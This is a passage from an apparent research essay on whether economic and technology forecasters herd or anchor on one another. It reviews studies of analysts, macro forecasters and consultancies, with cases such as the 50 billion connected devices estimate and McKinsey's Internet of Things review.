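Analysts' forecasts can also differ too much from one another and still rely on the same outside number. Cen, Hilary and Wei (2013) found that analysts' forecasts of earnings per share were too high for companies below their industry's median and too low for companies above it. The analysts seem to have anchored on the median.

The industry median is a poor guide to one company's earnings per share, because earnings per share depend on how many shares the company has issued. If a company splits each share in two, its earnings per share fall by half even though its business hasn't changed. The median is therefore a more arbitrary anchor than last year's earnings would be, and closer to the random number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The test of Bernhardt and colleagues also can't detect an anchoring error that affects every analyst who follows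 a company, because it cancels whatever the analysts have in common.

### Recommendations: too close together

Stock recommendations can't be checked against an agreed outcome, so Jegadeesh and Kim used share price reactions. They reasoned that investors know whether analysts like or dislike standing out. If analysts dislike it, one who moves away from the consensus must have strong evidence, and the price should react more to that move than to a move toward the consensus. If analysts like standing out, the price should react less to a move away. If they simply report what they find, distance from the consensus should not affect the reaction, because investors already know the consensus.

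They examined 49,255 one-level changes on a five-level scale from strong sell to strong buy, made by US analysts between 1993 and 2005. On the day of the change, prices rose an average of 2.0 percent relative to the market after upgrades and fell 3.1 percent after downgrades. Each additional level above the consensus added 0.75 percentage points to the return. An upgrade from hold to buy would therefore raise the price by about 1.5 percentage points more if the other analysts were all at hold than if they were all at strong buy. The effect was stronger for downgrades, which fits Chen and Jiang's finding that analysts hold back bad news. It was also stronger for analysts at large brokerages, and weaker when the existing recommendations were far apart.

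The extra return that followed contrarian calls had not faded after six months, as it should have if investors had been overreacting to them. According to *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), Emory University's account of the published article, Jegadeesh concludes that herding does little harm in the market because investors allow for it.

A harder objection is that analysts who learn late from the consensus would produce much the same pattern as analysts who herd. Suppose an analyst sees that everyone else rates a stock a buy, decides that they are probably right and upgrades from hold. The analyst has honestly learned from the consensus, but the upgrade gives investors no new information, so the price should hardly move. Jegadeesh and Kim got similar results after dropping recommendation changes that came within five days of another analyst's, but this removes only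 the quickest followers.

### Mergers and new jobs

Two more recent studies again find evidence of herding in earnings forecasts. Kim and Shim (2023), in *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, model forecasters who want to be either near the others or far from them. If they want to be near, adding forecasters brings the forecasts closer together and removing some spreads them out. If they want to be far, the reverse happens. Brokerage mergers provide a natural experiment. When two brokerages that both follow a company merge, they no longer need two analysts for it, so the number of forecasts falls for reasons that have little to do with the company. Kim and Shim found strong evidence that analysts had an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts followed.

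In the merger design, news about the company is unlikely to have caused the change in the number of analysts. But the spread of forecasts is indirect evidence. It may show that analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another's, but researchers must compare the forecasts with outcomes to tell whether they are too close to the consensus. A merger also disrupts the work of the analysts who remain.

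*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding in earnings forecasts after analysts change employer, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. Nguyen's doctoral thesis on the same question, *The Determinants of Financial Analysts’ Performance* (2019), uses 312,242 forecasts from 2005 to 2016. Nearly 10 percent of analysts changed jobs in any one year. After a move, they were 8.7 percent less likely to publish a bold forecast and slower to publish their first forecast of the year. Prices also reacted less to what they published. Analysts who moved with colleagues showed less of this behavior than those who moved alone, which supports Nguyen's explanation that newcomers are busy learning how an unfamiliar firm works.

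Nguyen compared forecasts for the same stock by analysts who did and did not move, and separately examined moves that followed mergers, to rule out the possibility that habitual herders change jobs more often. But the thesis measures boldness as Clement and Tse did, so the earlier objection applies here too. An analyst who spends the first months at a new firm on introductions and software has less time for research, and even an honest forecaster would then rely more on the consensus. The finding is good evidence that newcomers rely on other people's work, which is what matters to someone counting independent opinions, but it is less clear whether they rely on it too much.

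### How noise passes for herding

Forecasters can differ even when they have the same information and motives. One may use an odd model or give too much weight to a fixed belief about long-run growth. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, calls such differences noise, meaning anything that moves a forecast without making it more accurate. He shows that noise can make forecasters appear to herd even if none of them pays attention to the others.

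A common test of herding checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later revise downward. Random error can produce the same pattern in a forecaster who works alone. Suppose the consensus is 100 and there is nothing more to know, so 100 is also the best forecast. The forecaster's model adds or subtracts about 8 at random each month. If the January forecast is 108, the February forecast will be 100 on average, because the two months' errors are unrelated. The test would count that downward revision as herding.

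But January's forecast of 108 was also more likely than not to exceed the outcome, so the same forecaster is anti-herding when judged by forecast errors. If the typical error of the consensus is 10, the forecaster scores about 0.71 on the test of Bernhardt and colleagues, the same as the deliberate exaggerators described above.

The forecast of 108 is further from the others than the forecaster's information justifies, so the test result is correct under the definition used here. But the test can't distinguish noise from exaggeration. The difference matters mostly to a manager who wants better forecasts, and who would use better models to reduce noise but change the rewards to reduce exaggeration.

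Clements shows that slow updating can also look like herding. When forecasters who revise only occasionally do so, they catch up with news that the consensus already reflects, so they appear to follow it. He applied several tests to quarterly forecasts of US inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the pattern of results did not support herding. It was more consistent with forecasters who differed because of noise, or who had private information and an imperfect view of the past.

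Noise probably also accounts for part of the anti-herding in earnings forecasts. Chen and Jiang found that more able analysts exaggerate less, which would follow if their forecasts were simply less noisy. But analysts also exaggerate more when a stock's trading volume is higher, and they exaggerate good news more than bad when their brokerage has business with the company. Those patterns are harder to explain by noise and suggest a motive.

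### One set of forecasts, several verdicts

In the currency poll that Allayioti and Garratt studied, whether forecasters appear to herd depends heavily on the test. They ran each test separately for every forecaster with at least ten forecasts, across nine currencies and horizons of one, three and six months.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do forecasters later revise toward the current consensus? | Herding in 86% of cases |
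| The same, with an older consensus | Herding in 44% of cases |
| Do forecasts err on the side away from the consensus? | Neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and mostly anti-herding in the rest |
| Bernhardt and colleagues' score | Above 0.5, the anti-herding side, for about 77% of forecasters |

The first two figures come from the paper's introduction, and its detailed results put them slightly higher, at 89 and 46 percent. They differ because of what forecasters could have known. Forecasters don't see the current consensus while preparing their own figures, so the older consensus is the more realistic comparison, and using it removes about half of the apparent herding.

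Allayioti and Garratt attribute much of what remains to the effect that Clements described. That seems right, because a noisy forecaster would fail the revision test in one direction and the error test in the other, and most of these results fit that pattern. The forecasters' poor accuracy also suggests plenty of noise. At horizons of up to six months, more than 90 percent of them did worse than they would have by always predicting no change in the exchange rate. Allayioti and Garratt think that some forecasters also deliberately differ from the others, to attract clients or to match their bank's trading positions, but the tests can't separate that from noise.

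### What reconciles the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Researchers who measured how closely forecasts clustered found herding, while those who compared earnings forecasts with outcomes mostly found the opposite. The outcome-based tests are a more reliable way to judge whether analysts give their own information too little weight, because forecasts can cluster for many reasons other than herding. In those tests, analysts on average gave their own information too much weight in earnings forecasts, a fairly consistent result across two countries and several methods.

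Recommendations seem to be an exception. An analyst can set an earnings forecast a few cents from the consensus and attract little notice. But there are only five recommendations to choose from, and a lone "sell" is conspicuous and may anger the company's managers. An earnings forecast can also be checked against the actual result within months, while an analyst can defend a recommendation for years. The coarse scale also makes cascades easier, as the theory in the previous section predicts.

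Even among numerical forecasts, analysts' bias depends on what they are forecasting. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao found that analysts underreact to news when forecasting earnings, so actual earnings tend to exceed even a raised forecast. Anchoring on their own earlier forecasts would produce this pattern. But analysts overreact when forecasting companies' capital expenditure, which tends to fall short of a raised forecast. Findings about earnings forecasts are therefore a doubtful guide to forecasts of spending on data centers.

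Studies disagree about how career stage affects herding. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as did Clement and Tse. After controlling for differences in information, Zitzewitz found that inexperienced analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus more than their seniors did. Chen and Jiang also controlled for information and found that analysts misweighted it less early in their careers. Naujoks and colleagues found no relationship with experience in German earnings forecasts, and Jegadeesh and Kim found none in US recommendations. Newcomers probably stay near the consensus largely because they know less, and any strategic difference between them and experienced analysts is probably too small or too variable to show up reliably.

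An average across all analysts can also hide differences between them. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren used machine learning to sort forecast revisions into five types, including "herder," "contrarian" and "independent." When a consensus drew on a more varied mix of types, the individual forecasts were further apart and the consensus was more accurate. A reader might therefore learn more from how the analysts made their forecasts than from a single verdict on whether they herd.

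For long-range technology forecasts, none of these tests is much help yet. The test of Bernhardt and colleagues needs many separate outcomes, and it fails when there is only one and it lies outside the range of forecasts. Suppose twenty banks forecast spending on AI in one year and every forecast is too low. The test averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that exceed the outcome (0 percent) and the share of forecasts below the consensus that fall short of it (100 percent). The result is 0.5, the score for perfect honesty, and it would be the same if nineteen of the banks had based their figures on the twentieth's.

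## Do institutions anchor on each other's estimates?

Before outcomes are known, readers can learn something about how independent forecasts are by checking whether one institution changes its figure after another publishes. This is easiest in economic forecasting, where dozens of banks, companies and official bodies forecast the same growth and inflation rates and revise them every month. Technology figures are revised too rarely for this kind of analysis, but successive documents often repeat the same number, and readers can trace the repetition.

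### The pull of last month's average

Several studies use the same monthly poll by Consensus Economics, a British company that publishes each forecast with the forecaster's name. From January of one year to December of the next, each forecaster gives up to 24 forecasts of the same annual figure. When making a forecast, they can see the others' forecasts from the previous month but not from the current one.

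Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, used the poll's forecasts of economic growth in the United States, Britain and Japan for 1993 to 1996. They estimated how each new forecast depended on the forecaster's own previous figure, the group's previous average and how far apart the group had been. For the 17 US firms together, the result was:

new forecast = 0.38 + 0.85 × own last forecast + 0.04 × last group average − 0.20 × last spread of the group

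If the group's average had been one percentage point higher, a typical US forecaster would have published a figure 0.04 points higher. This effect is statistically significant but tiny, although Gallo and colleagues call imitation in the United States quite strong.

Firms followed the group average more strongly in Britain, where 19 of the 31 gave it a significantly positive weight. One firm gave it a weight of 0.57 and its own last forecast 0.41. British subsidiaries of foreign companies followed the group less. Granger had earlier noted that British forecasters also tended to cluster around the Treasury's forecast. That would be a clearer case of institutions anchoring on an official figure, but the study did not test it.

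Gallo and colleagues suspect that forecasters pay too much attention to one another and too little to the economy. In December 1995, every US forecaster in the poll put that year's growth between 2.6 and 3.4 percent. The preliminary official figure was 2.1 percent. The US government changed how it calculated growth at about that time, which may explain much of the miss. Even so, a reader who had treated the range of forecasts as a margin of error would have been misled.

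Forecasters who put positive weight on other people's forecasts are herding in the narrow sense only if that weight is too large. Reslow (2019), in *Inefficient Use of Competitors' Forecasts?*, found that it was far too small. The study covers 179,310 forecasts of growth and inflation from the same poll, made by 591 forecasters in ten countries between 1995 and 2017. Reslow estimated the weights that forecasters used, then the weights that would have predicted the outcome best.

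| | Weight on own last forecast | Weight on the others' last average |
|---|---|---|
| What forecasters did | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| What would have been most accurate | 0.05 | 0.92 |

Suppose a forecaster predicted growth of 1 percent last month and then learns that the others predicted 3 percent on average. Leaving aside the constant terms, the typical forecaster would move to about 1.4 percent, but the most accurate weights would give about 2.8 percent. This is because the poll has about 20 forecasters per country, so if they are equally well informed, each should give their own view about one-twentieth of the weight.

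Overconfidence alone is an unlikely explanation. Reslow calculates that forecasters would have to think their own information about 100 times as precise as anyone else's. Reslow suggests instead that large revisions are embarrassing. A bank that jumped from 1 to 3 percent in a month without major news would have to explain what was wrong with its earlier figure, so it moves in small steps. Forecasters give little weight to others' forecasts nearly two years before the outcome, but by the last month they weight the others' average and their own last forecast about equally.

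The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that forecasters mostly stick to their own last figure and give some weight to the group. Gallo and colleagues asked whether that weight was above zero, while Reslow asked whether it was as large as it should be. Reslow's evidence indicates that these forecasters anchor on their own earlier figures and don't herd.

Even so, their forecasts are far from independent by the end. If each month a forecaster keeps 82 percent of their distance from the others and no news arrives, less than a tenth of the original disagreement is left after a year. Forecasters who followed Reslow's accuracy-maximizing weights would converge almost at once. Each would be more accurate, but a reader would gain little by averaging their forecasts, as in the first section's example.

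### When the IMF or the OECD publishes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, each publish economic forecasts twice a year. Newspapers report these forecasts widely, so they are obvious candidates for other forecasters to anchor on.

Takagi and Kucur (2008), in *Comparing the Information Contents of IMF and OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether private forecasters follow the IMF and OECD, using forecasts for 33 countries from 1994 to 2003. They measured the gap between each new IMF or OECD forecast and the average private forecast just beforehand, and how much of that gap the private average had closed by the next poll, allowing for the direction it was already moving. The table gives the share of the gap to the IMF's forecast that private forecasters closed, with ranges across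 four estimation methods.

| Countries | Growth, current year | Growth, next year | Inflation, current year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Rest of Europe | 8–9% | 11–13% | 13–15% | 9–10% |
| Asia-Pacific | None found | None found | 42–53% | 16–20% |
| Latin America | None found | 30–33% | None found | 62% |

Private forecasters showed no consistent response in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies that includes the United States, Japan and Germany. In the rest of Europe, they closed about 15 percent of the gap for current-year growth. The results for the OECD were similar where a comparison was possible.

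Accuracy doesn't explain which institutions forecasters followed. The OECD had the smallest errors for current-year growth in 19 of 23 countries, and it did at least as well as the IMF and the private average in every G7 country. Private forecasters in the G7 still ignored it. Takagi and Kucur suggest that forecasters may give more weight to an official body where other information is scarce, as in forecasts for Latin America a year ahead. If that is right, a prominent early estimate could have considerable influence on forecasts of a new technology with few reliable statistics.

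The 62 percent figure may depend heavily on Brazil, where very high inflation gave the IMF's year-ahead forecasts a typical error of more than 500 percentage points. In the test, private forecasters would also appear to follow the IMF if both were responding to the same new data and the IMF happened to publish first. Takagi and Kucur also report strong evidence that private forecasters herd among themselves, since their average forecast tended to keep moving in the same direction. But Clements showed that forecasters who update slowly would produce the same pattern.

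Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?*, found, more surprisingly, that private forecasters in the G7 place their figures away from those of the IMF and the OECD for about three months after a release. Consensus Economics prints the latest official figures in its survey, so the forecasters almost certainly saw them.

An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Zimmermann's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Trade Determinants and Current Account Forecasts*, covers more than 60,000 forecasts of growth, inflation, government budgets and current accounts, which record a country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world. The data start as early as 1989 and end in 2010. The chapter uses the test by Bernhardt and colleagues described in the previous section, but replaces the consensus with the official figure. A score above 0.5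 therefore means that private forecasts were too far from the official figure.

For the current year, the score was 0.60 against the IMF and 0.57 against the OECD. Private forecasters placed their forecasts away from the IMF's in 23 of 28 combinations of country and variable, and away from the OECD's in 18. They clearly herded in a few cases, including French inflation (0.36 against the OECD) and next-year German growth (0.44 against the IMF).

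Frenkel and colleagues describe the behavior as intentional, but the scores can't establish that. Noise alone can produce scores above 0.5, as it can in tests against the consensus. The scores do count against the idea that private forecasters in rich countries copy official ones too closely.

That fits Takagi and Kucur's result for the G7, where private forecasters did not move toward official figures. The two studies differ mainly in coverage, since Frenkel and colleagues didn't study the smaller European, Asian and Latin American economies where Takagi and Kucur found most of the influence.

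### The pull of the last published number

Institutions can share an anchor without looking at one another's forecasts if they start from the same official statistic. Campbell and Sharpe (2007) tested this with monthly US data such as retail sales and consumer confidence in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, a Federal Reserve working paper that a finance journal published in 2009. They used average forecasts from a Money Market Services survey, mostly covering the early 1990s to March 2006.

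Suppose last month's reading was 100 and the evidence now points to 110. Forecasters who give the old reading 30 percent of the weight will publish 107, and the outcome will exceed their forecast by 3 on average. More generally, if they give the old reading a weight of w,

average error = w / (1 − w) × (forecast − last reading)

The error is therefore predictable from how far the forecast has moved from the last reading. If nobody anchors, w and the average error are both zero.

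Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring in eight of ten series, on either the previous month's reading or the average of the previous three months. The typical excess weight on the anchor was about 30 percent. For consumer confidence it was about 40 percent, so the average forecast should have been 71 percent further from the last reading than it was. For retail sales it was only about 20 percent, but the anchor still predicted a quarter of the variation in forecasters' errors.

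Bond traders seem to have known about this anchoring. Campbell and Sharpe looked at US government bond yields from five minutes before each data release to ten minutes after it. Yields hardly responded to the part of the forecast error that anchoring could predict, but they did respond to the rest. Traders had many chances to learn because the same series come out every month, whereas readers of a forecast for 2035 get no such practice.

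Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found the opposite for one of these series, the purchasing managers' index. The index summarizes a monthly survey of US manufacturers and is one of the earliest signs of how the economy is doing. They applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to 11,842 forecasts by 224 firms from 1998 to 2014, using the previous month's index in place of the consensus. The score was 0.56, so forecasters on the whole moved too far from the last reading. Their forecasts also tended to be too far from one another, and firms that exaggerated in one way usually exaggerated in the other.

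The test indicated exaggeration in 56 percent of the 16 years and anchoring in 12.5 percent. Among firms with at least ten forecasts, about 18 percent moved too far from the last reading and none showed anchoring.

The choice of series explains some of the conflict. The purchasing managers' index was one of the two series for which Campbell and Sharpe did not find significant anchoring, although they did find it after dropping months that followed unusually large changes. Random errors in individual forecasts may explain more. Campbell and Sharpe tested the average forecast, where these errors largely cancel, while Broughton and Lobo tested individual forecasts. If every forecaster leans toward last month's number and also makes a fairly large random error, the average can be too close to that number while the individual forecasts appear to be too far from it. The shared lean matters more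 to someone who relies on the average.

According to Broughton and Lobo, Hess and Orbe raised a more basic objection to Campbell and Sharpe's method in 2013, arguing that forecasters use much more information than last month's reading. When Hess and Orbe added other economic data to the test, those data accounted for more than half of the apparent anchoring. The typical estimate of 30 percent excess weight is therefore probably too high, but some anchoring may remain.

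### Fifty billion connected devices

Estimates of how many devices would be connected to the Internet by 2020 show how a technology figure can spread. In April 2010 Hans Vestberg, the chief executive of Ericsson, told shareholders that there would be 50 billion. Ericsson sells equipment for mobile networks, so the forecast implied growth in its own market.

A year later Cisco, which sells Internet routers and switches, published the same number in a white paper by Dave Evans. Evans counted phones, tablets and computers as well as objects such as sensors and cars, and put the total at 12.5 billion in 2010, 25 billion in 2015 and 50 billion in 2020. The main inputs the paper cited were an estimate by the research firm Forrester that there were 500 million connected devices in 2003, and a finding by researchers in China, from Internet routing data, that the Internet doubled in size every 5.32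 years.

Those inputs don't lead to 50 billion. At that rate, 500 million devices in 2003 would have become about 1.2 billion in 2010, a tenth of Cisco's figure for that year, and fewer than 5 billion in 2020. Applied to 12.5 billion devices in 2010, the same rate gives about 46 billion in 2020. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 12.5 billion figure, which the cited growth rate cannot explain. The matching totals don't show whether Cisco settled on a number close to Ericsson's and then looked for a way to derive it, or had device counts that the paper did not set out.

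Banks and market researchers then published a wide range of figures, partly because they were counting different things. In 2013 Morgan Stanley forecast 75 billion devices by 2020, while Gartner forecast 26 billion, leaving out computers, tablets and smartphones. In 2014 Goldman Sachs wrote of 28 billion "things". Comparing Gartner's 26 billion directly with Cisco's 50 billion would have exaggerated the disagreement, since Cisco's total included billions of phones and computers that Gartner's did not. McKinsey also estimated what connected devices would be worth, and the next section compares those estimates with the outcome.

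The original forecasters soon lowered their estimates. By 2015 Ericsson expected 26 billion devices of all kinds in 2020, about half its earlier figure, and in 2016 Cisco's regular traffic forecast also gave 26 billion. By then Gartner had reduced its narrower figure to about 21 billion.

In late 2020 the market research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.7 billion active connected devices. Of these, 11.7 billion were connected objects, and the rest were phones, computers and similar devices. Ericsson and Cisco, whose forecasts included phones and computers, had predicted more than twice the total. Gartner's 2013 forecast of 26 billion covered only connected objects, so the comparable figure is 11.7 billion, and this forecast was also more than twice too high. The 2020 figures are inexact because nobody can count every device, but measurement error is unlikely to explain gaps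 this large.

### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

A claim from the dot-com boom is easier to trace. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a white paper that included an estimate that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The paper attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest long-distance carriers of Internet traffic, but cited a white paper by Inktomi, a software company, which attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. A reader could have found the same figure under the names of a government department, a software company and a network operator, all of which led back to O'Dell.

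The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, compared such claims with the available data and concluded in a set of slides, *Internet growth myths*, that traffic was only about doubling each year. Meanwhile, the claim of faster growth had spread, and the claimed rate had risen slightly. *Business Week* wrote in October 2000 that traffic was doubling every three months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book the same year that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko found that nobody had produced hard data to support these claims.

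The rates sound more alike than they are:

| Traffic or capacity doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | About 4,100-fold |
| 100 days | About 12.5-fold | About 2,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 8-fold |

If traffic only doubled each year, a company that built its network for traffic doubling every 100 days would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years. No company overbuilt by that much, but Odlyzko concluded that there was a glut of optical fiber that would take a long time to absorb.

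The claim probably began with something true. Traffic seems to have doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the web was bringing large numbers of people online. UUNET's own network also grew very quickly, and in a talk at Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell spoke of its capacity doubling every four months. Nearly all the claims UUNET and its parent company, WorldCom, made between 1998 and 2000 seem to have been about capacity, but the people who repeated them wrote about traffic.

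Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. O'Dell measured capacity in OC12-miles, which multiply the length of the lines by how much data they can carry. A company that doubles the length of its network doubles its OC12-miles, even if its customers send no more data. UUNET's capacity could also have grown faster than the Internet's because the company was taking business from rivals or building ahead of demand.

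Odlyzko (2010), in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, blames gullibility, which he calls the main cause of financial bubbles. That seems a little unfair to the first people who repeated the claim, since UUNET's engineers were in a better position than almost anyone to know how fast the Internet was growing. It is a fairer description of those still repeating it in 2000. By then, the claimed rate implied that traffic should have grown about 150-fold in two years, and other network operators could have checked that against their own records.

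### What a shared source proves

The Commerce Department's figure came from O'Dell, so it was not a separate measurement. If O'Dell's claim was wrong, or was about something other than traffic, the department's figure was wrong too. Someone counting estimates of Internet growth in 1998 should therefore have counted the department, Inktomi and UUNET as one estimate.

The citation doesn't show that the department had no other grounds for believing the figure, since citations usually leave out what else the writer knew. Its staff may have asked other network operators, found that 100 days sounded about right, and then cited the most quotable source. In that case the repetition would be some independent evidence for the figure, as with Coady's follower who chooses carefully whom to follow.

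A missing citation is not evidence that two estimates are independent. Ericsson and Cisco could have arrived at 50 billion connected devices separately, since forecasters like round numbers, or Cisco could have taken the figure from Ericsson without leaving a record. Two institutions can also cite different reports that both rely on a third, which is one reason to trace the inputs to estimates of AI's effect on growth as well as the headline numbers.

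Goldman's test is whether the institution could have reached a different answer if the claim had been false, and it is often more useful than a citation. A rival network operator that checked its own traffic records would pass, even if it then quoted UUNET's figure. A magazine with no traffic data would fail because it had no way to check the claim.

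## How accurate have consultancies and agencies been about new technologies?

Consultancies, market research firms and official agencies have published many forecasts about new technologies, but hardly anyone has scored them systematically. The evidence consists of a few reviews firms made of their own work, academic studies that mostly cover other kinds of forecasters, and cases people remember because something went badly wrong.

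### Why so few forecasts get a score

Many forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* compared what leading market research firms had told clients in the early and mid-1990s with the state of the industry in 1998, and found many of the predictions hard to call either right or wrong. Analysts had said, for example, that token ring, an office networking technology, would keep losing market share, but not that customers should abandon it. Gartner warned in 1996 that more than half of all vendors would close or be bought within five years, which was little help to customers who needed to know which ones.

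Other forecasts are precise but describe something nobody can observe. For example, *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021) describes McKinsey's estimates for sensors and machines connected to computer networks as estimates of potential economic value. They include consumer benefits that don't appear in GDP, and McKinsey did not adjust them for risk or probability. If the value fails to appear, defenders can always reply that the potential was there and companies failed to capture it.

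Definitions also shift, as they did in the forecasts of 50 billion connected devices. Market research firms sell their full reports to clients, so outsiders often see only a headline number in a press release, without the assumptions needed to check it.

When outsiders check forecasts, they often pick ones already known to have failed. TahawulTech's *Predictions gone wrong* (2013) includes a 2009 forecast by the market research firm IDC that 444 million personal computers would be sold in 2013, when the actual number was about 314 million. Laptop Mag's *10 Worst Tech Predictions of All Time* includes forecasts by IDC, Gartner and IHS that Windows Phone would be the second most popular smartphone system by 2015. All three firms made these forecasts soon after Nokia agreed to build phones with Microsoft, so they may have agreed for little more reason than that they were reacting to the same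 news.

Lists of failed forecasts leave out the successes, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In 2006, for example, before the iPhone was released, the research firm Informa expected smartphones to make up more than 25 percent of the phone market in 2011. The actual share was about 31 percent, according to BGR, a technology news site.

### Gartner's review of its own predictions

In 1997 Gartner reviewed 400 "strategic planning assumptions" that it had given clients in 1992 and concluded that 71 percent had been accurate. Accuracy ranged from 68 percent for business applications and their development to 73 percent for computer platforms and operating systems. According to Computerworld, Gartner took the result as a sign that it was striking the right balance between obvious and difficult predictions.

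The figure can't show that, because it doesn't account for how difficult the predictions were. Suppose half of the 400 were near certainties, of which 95 percent came true, and the other half were hard to call, of which 47 percent did. The overall rate would be 71 percent, even though the firm had done no better than a coin toss on the questions where clients most needed help. Whether 71 percent is a good rate also depends on how confident Gartner had been. It would be excellent for predictions Gartner had called 70 percent likely and poor for predictions it had called 95 percent likely. Gartner also judged its own predictions and had a reputation to protect.

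This kind of review also leaves out what a firm failed to predict. The World Wide Web took off in about 1993, in the middle of the period Gartner reviewed, and Computerworld found that the web had caught most research firms by surprise. Meta Group, one of Gartner's rivals, did not mention the web when it described the networking sessions at its 1993 conference. IDC's printed papers for a 1996 forum did not mention Linux, which rose from seventh to fourth place among operating systems within the following year. Neither omission would lower a hit rate, but a client planning a computer network would have suffered more from missing the web than from several wrong predictions about existing products.

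Computerworld's own comparison was informal, but its journalists had no stake in the result. They found that the firms did well on established technologies such as mainframes and storage, and less well where the market was new or changing quickly. The firms were better at predicting the direction of change than its size or timing. In 1996 IDC correctly expected Microsoft's Windows NT to gain ground among servers, but it also forecast that shipments of a rival system, Novell's NetWare, would grow by 25 percent in 1997, when in fact they fell by 9.4 percent. Gartner expected most leading software design tools to support a method called object orientation by 1994, but most did not do so until 1998.

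The largest error, which had little to do with technology, was IDC's 1996 forecast that the world semiconductor market would reach $300 billion within two years. The 1998 figure was closer to $125 billion, partly because of the Asian financial crisis. IDC could hardly be blamed for missing the crisis, since the World Bank missed it too, but a client who had built a factory because of the forecast would have lost the same amount whether or not IDC was at fault.

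### McKinsey's review of the Internet of Things

McKinsey deserves credit for checking one of its prominent forecasts and publishing the comparison. In 2015 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the Internet of Things could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025, with an intermediate range of $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion for 2020. In the 2021 review, Chui and colleagues put the value captured in 2020 at $1.6 trillion, which they describe as in the lower end of the 2020 range.

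Their detailed estimates are less favorable. The table shows some of the physical settings into which they divided the total.

| Setting | 2015 estimate for 2020, $ billions | 2021 estimate for 2020, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 |
| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 |
| All nine settings | 1,100–3,600 | 740–1,600 |

The headline figure of $1.6 trillion is the top of the new range, and Chui and colleagues give $1.3 trillion elsewhere in the report. Their range allows for a true figure below $1.1 trillion, which would be below the 2015 range. For vehicles, even the highest new estimate is below the lowest from 2015. Homes were the only setting where the estimates rose, mainly because people bought robot vacuum cleaners and voice assistants faster than McKinsey had expected.

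The 2020 figure is also an estimate. McKinsey calculated the value of each use from the share of potential users who had adopted it, its effect on costs or revenue, and the size of the activity affected. The first two inputs came from experts' collective judgment, for 2020 as well as for future years. The review therefore compares two McKinsey estimates made by the same method. The firm also advises companies on the Internet of Things and had served more than 350 large clients in the field, so it had a commercial interest in concluding that the opportunity was still large.

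Chui and colleagues reduced the range for 2025 to $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion. They attributed about three-quarters of the cut at the top of the range to slower adoption, and the rest to smaller benefits where companies had adopted the technology. Many manufacturers had run trials and never expanded them. But the review forecast $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion for 2030, and the top of that range was slightly higher than the top of the original range for 2025. In effect, McKinsey postponed its original forecast by about five years. The value would have had to grow by about 32 percent a year to rise from $1.6 trillion in 2020 to the top of the new 2025 range.

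Nobody can say whether McKinsey's forecast came true. *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025), from the trade publication Consultancy.uk, reported at the end of 2025 that McKinsey had not reviewed the forecast again and that there was no officially accepted measure of the technology's value. Several reports published that year were still anchored to the original range of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion, citing it as current four years after McKinsey had cut it.

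Consultancies don't always guess too high. The same article describes a Boston Consulting Group forecast that banks' revenue from payments would grow by about 6 percent a year and reach $2.1 trillion in 2026. By 2024 revenue had reached $1.9 trillion and was growing at 8.8 percent. Unlike the Internet of Things, payments were a large and well-measured business when the firm made its forecast.

### Mobile phones and the claim of tenfold errors

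The best-known outside comparison suggests that forecasts have instead been too low. The investor Vinod Khosla reviewed forecasts of mobile-phone growth by firms such as Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and Jupiter between 2000 and 2010. *Exponential Organizations*, a business book that recounts his review, reports that the experts predicted growth of 10 to 16 percent each time, that the industry then doubled within two years, and that the experts were wrong by a factor of ten.

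That exaggerates the error, partly because it compares yearly growth with growth over two years. The error can be checked against figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that compiles telephone statistics. UN News' *Number of cell phone subscribers to hit 4 billion this year* (2008) reports that subscriptions grew by nearly 25 percent a year between 2000 and 2008, or about 56 percent every two years. They then rose from 4 billion at the end of 2008 to about 5.3 billion in 2010, according to an ITU estimate in mobiForge's *5.3bn mobile subscribers, nearly 1bn with high speed mobile web access*.

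| Year of forecast | Predicted yearly growth | Same rate over two years | Two-year growth according to the book | Two-year growth in subscriptions, from ITU figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 16% | 35% | 100% | About 56% |
| 2004 | 14% | 30% | 100% | About 56% |
| 2006 | 12% | 25% | 100% | About 56% |
| 2008 | 10% | 21% | 100% | About 32% |

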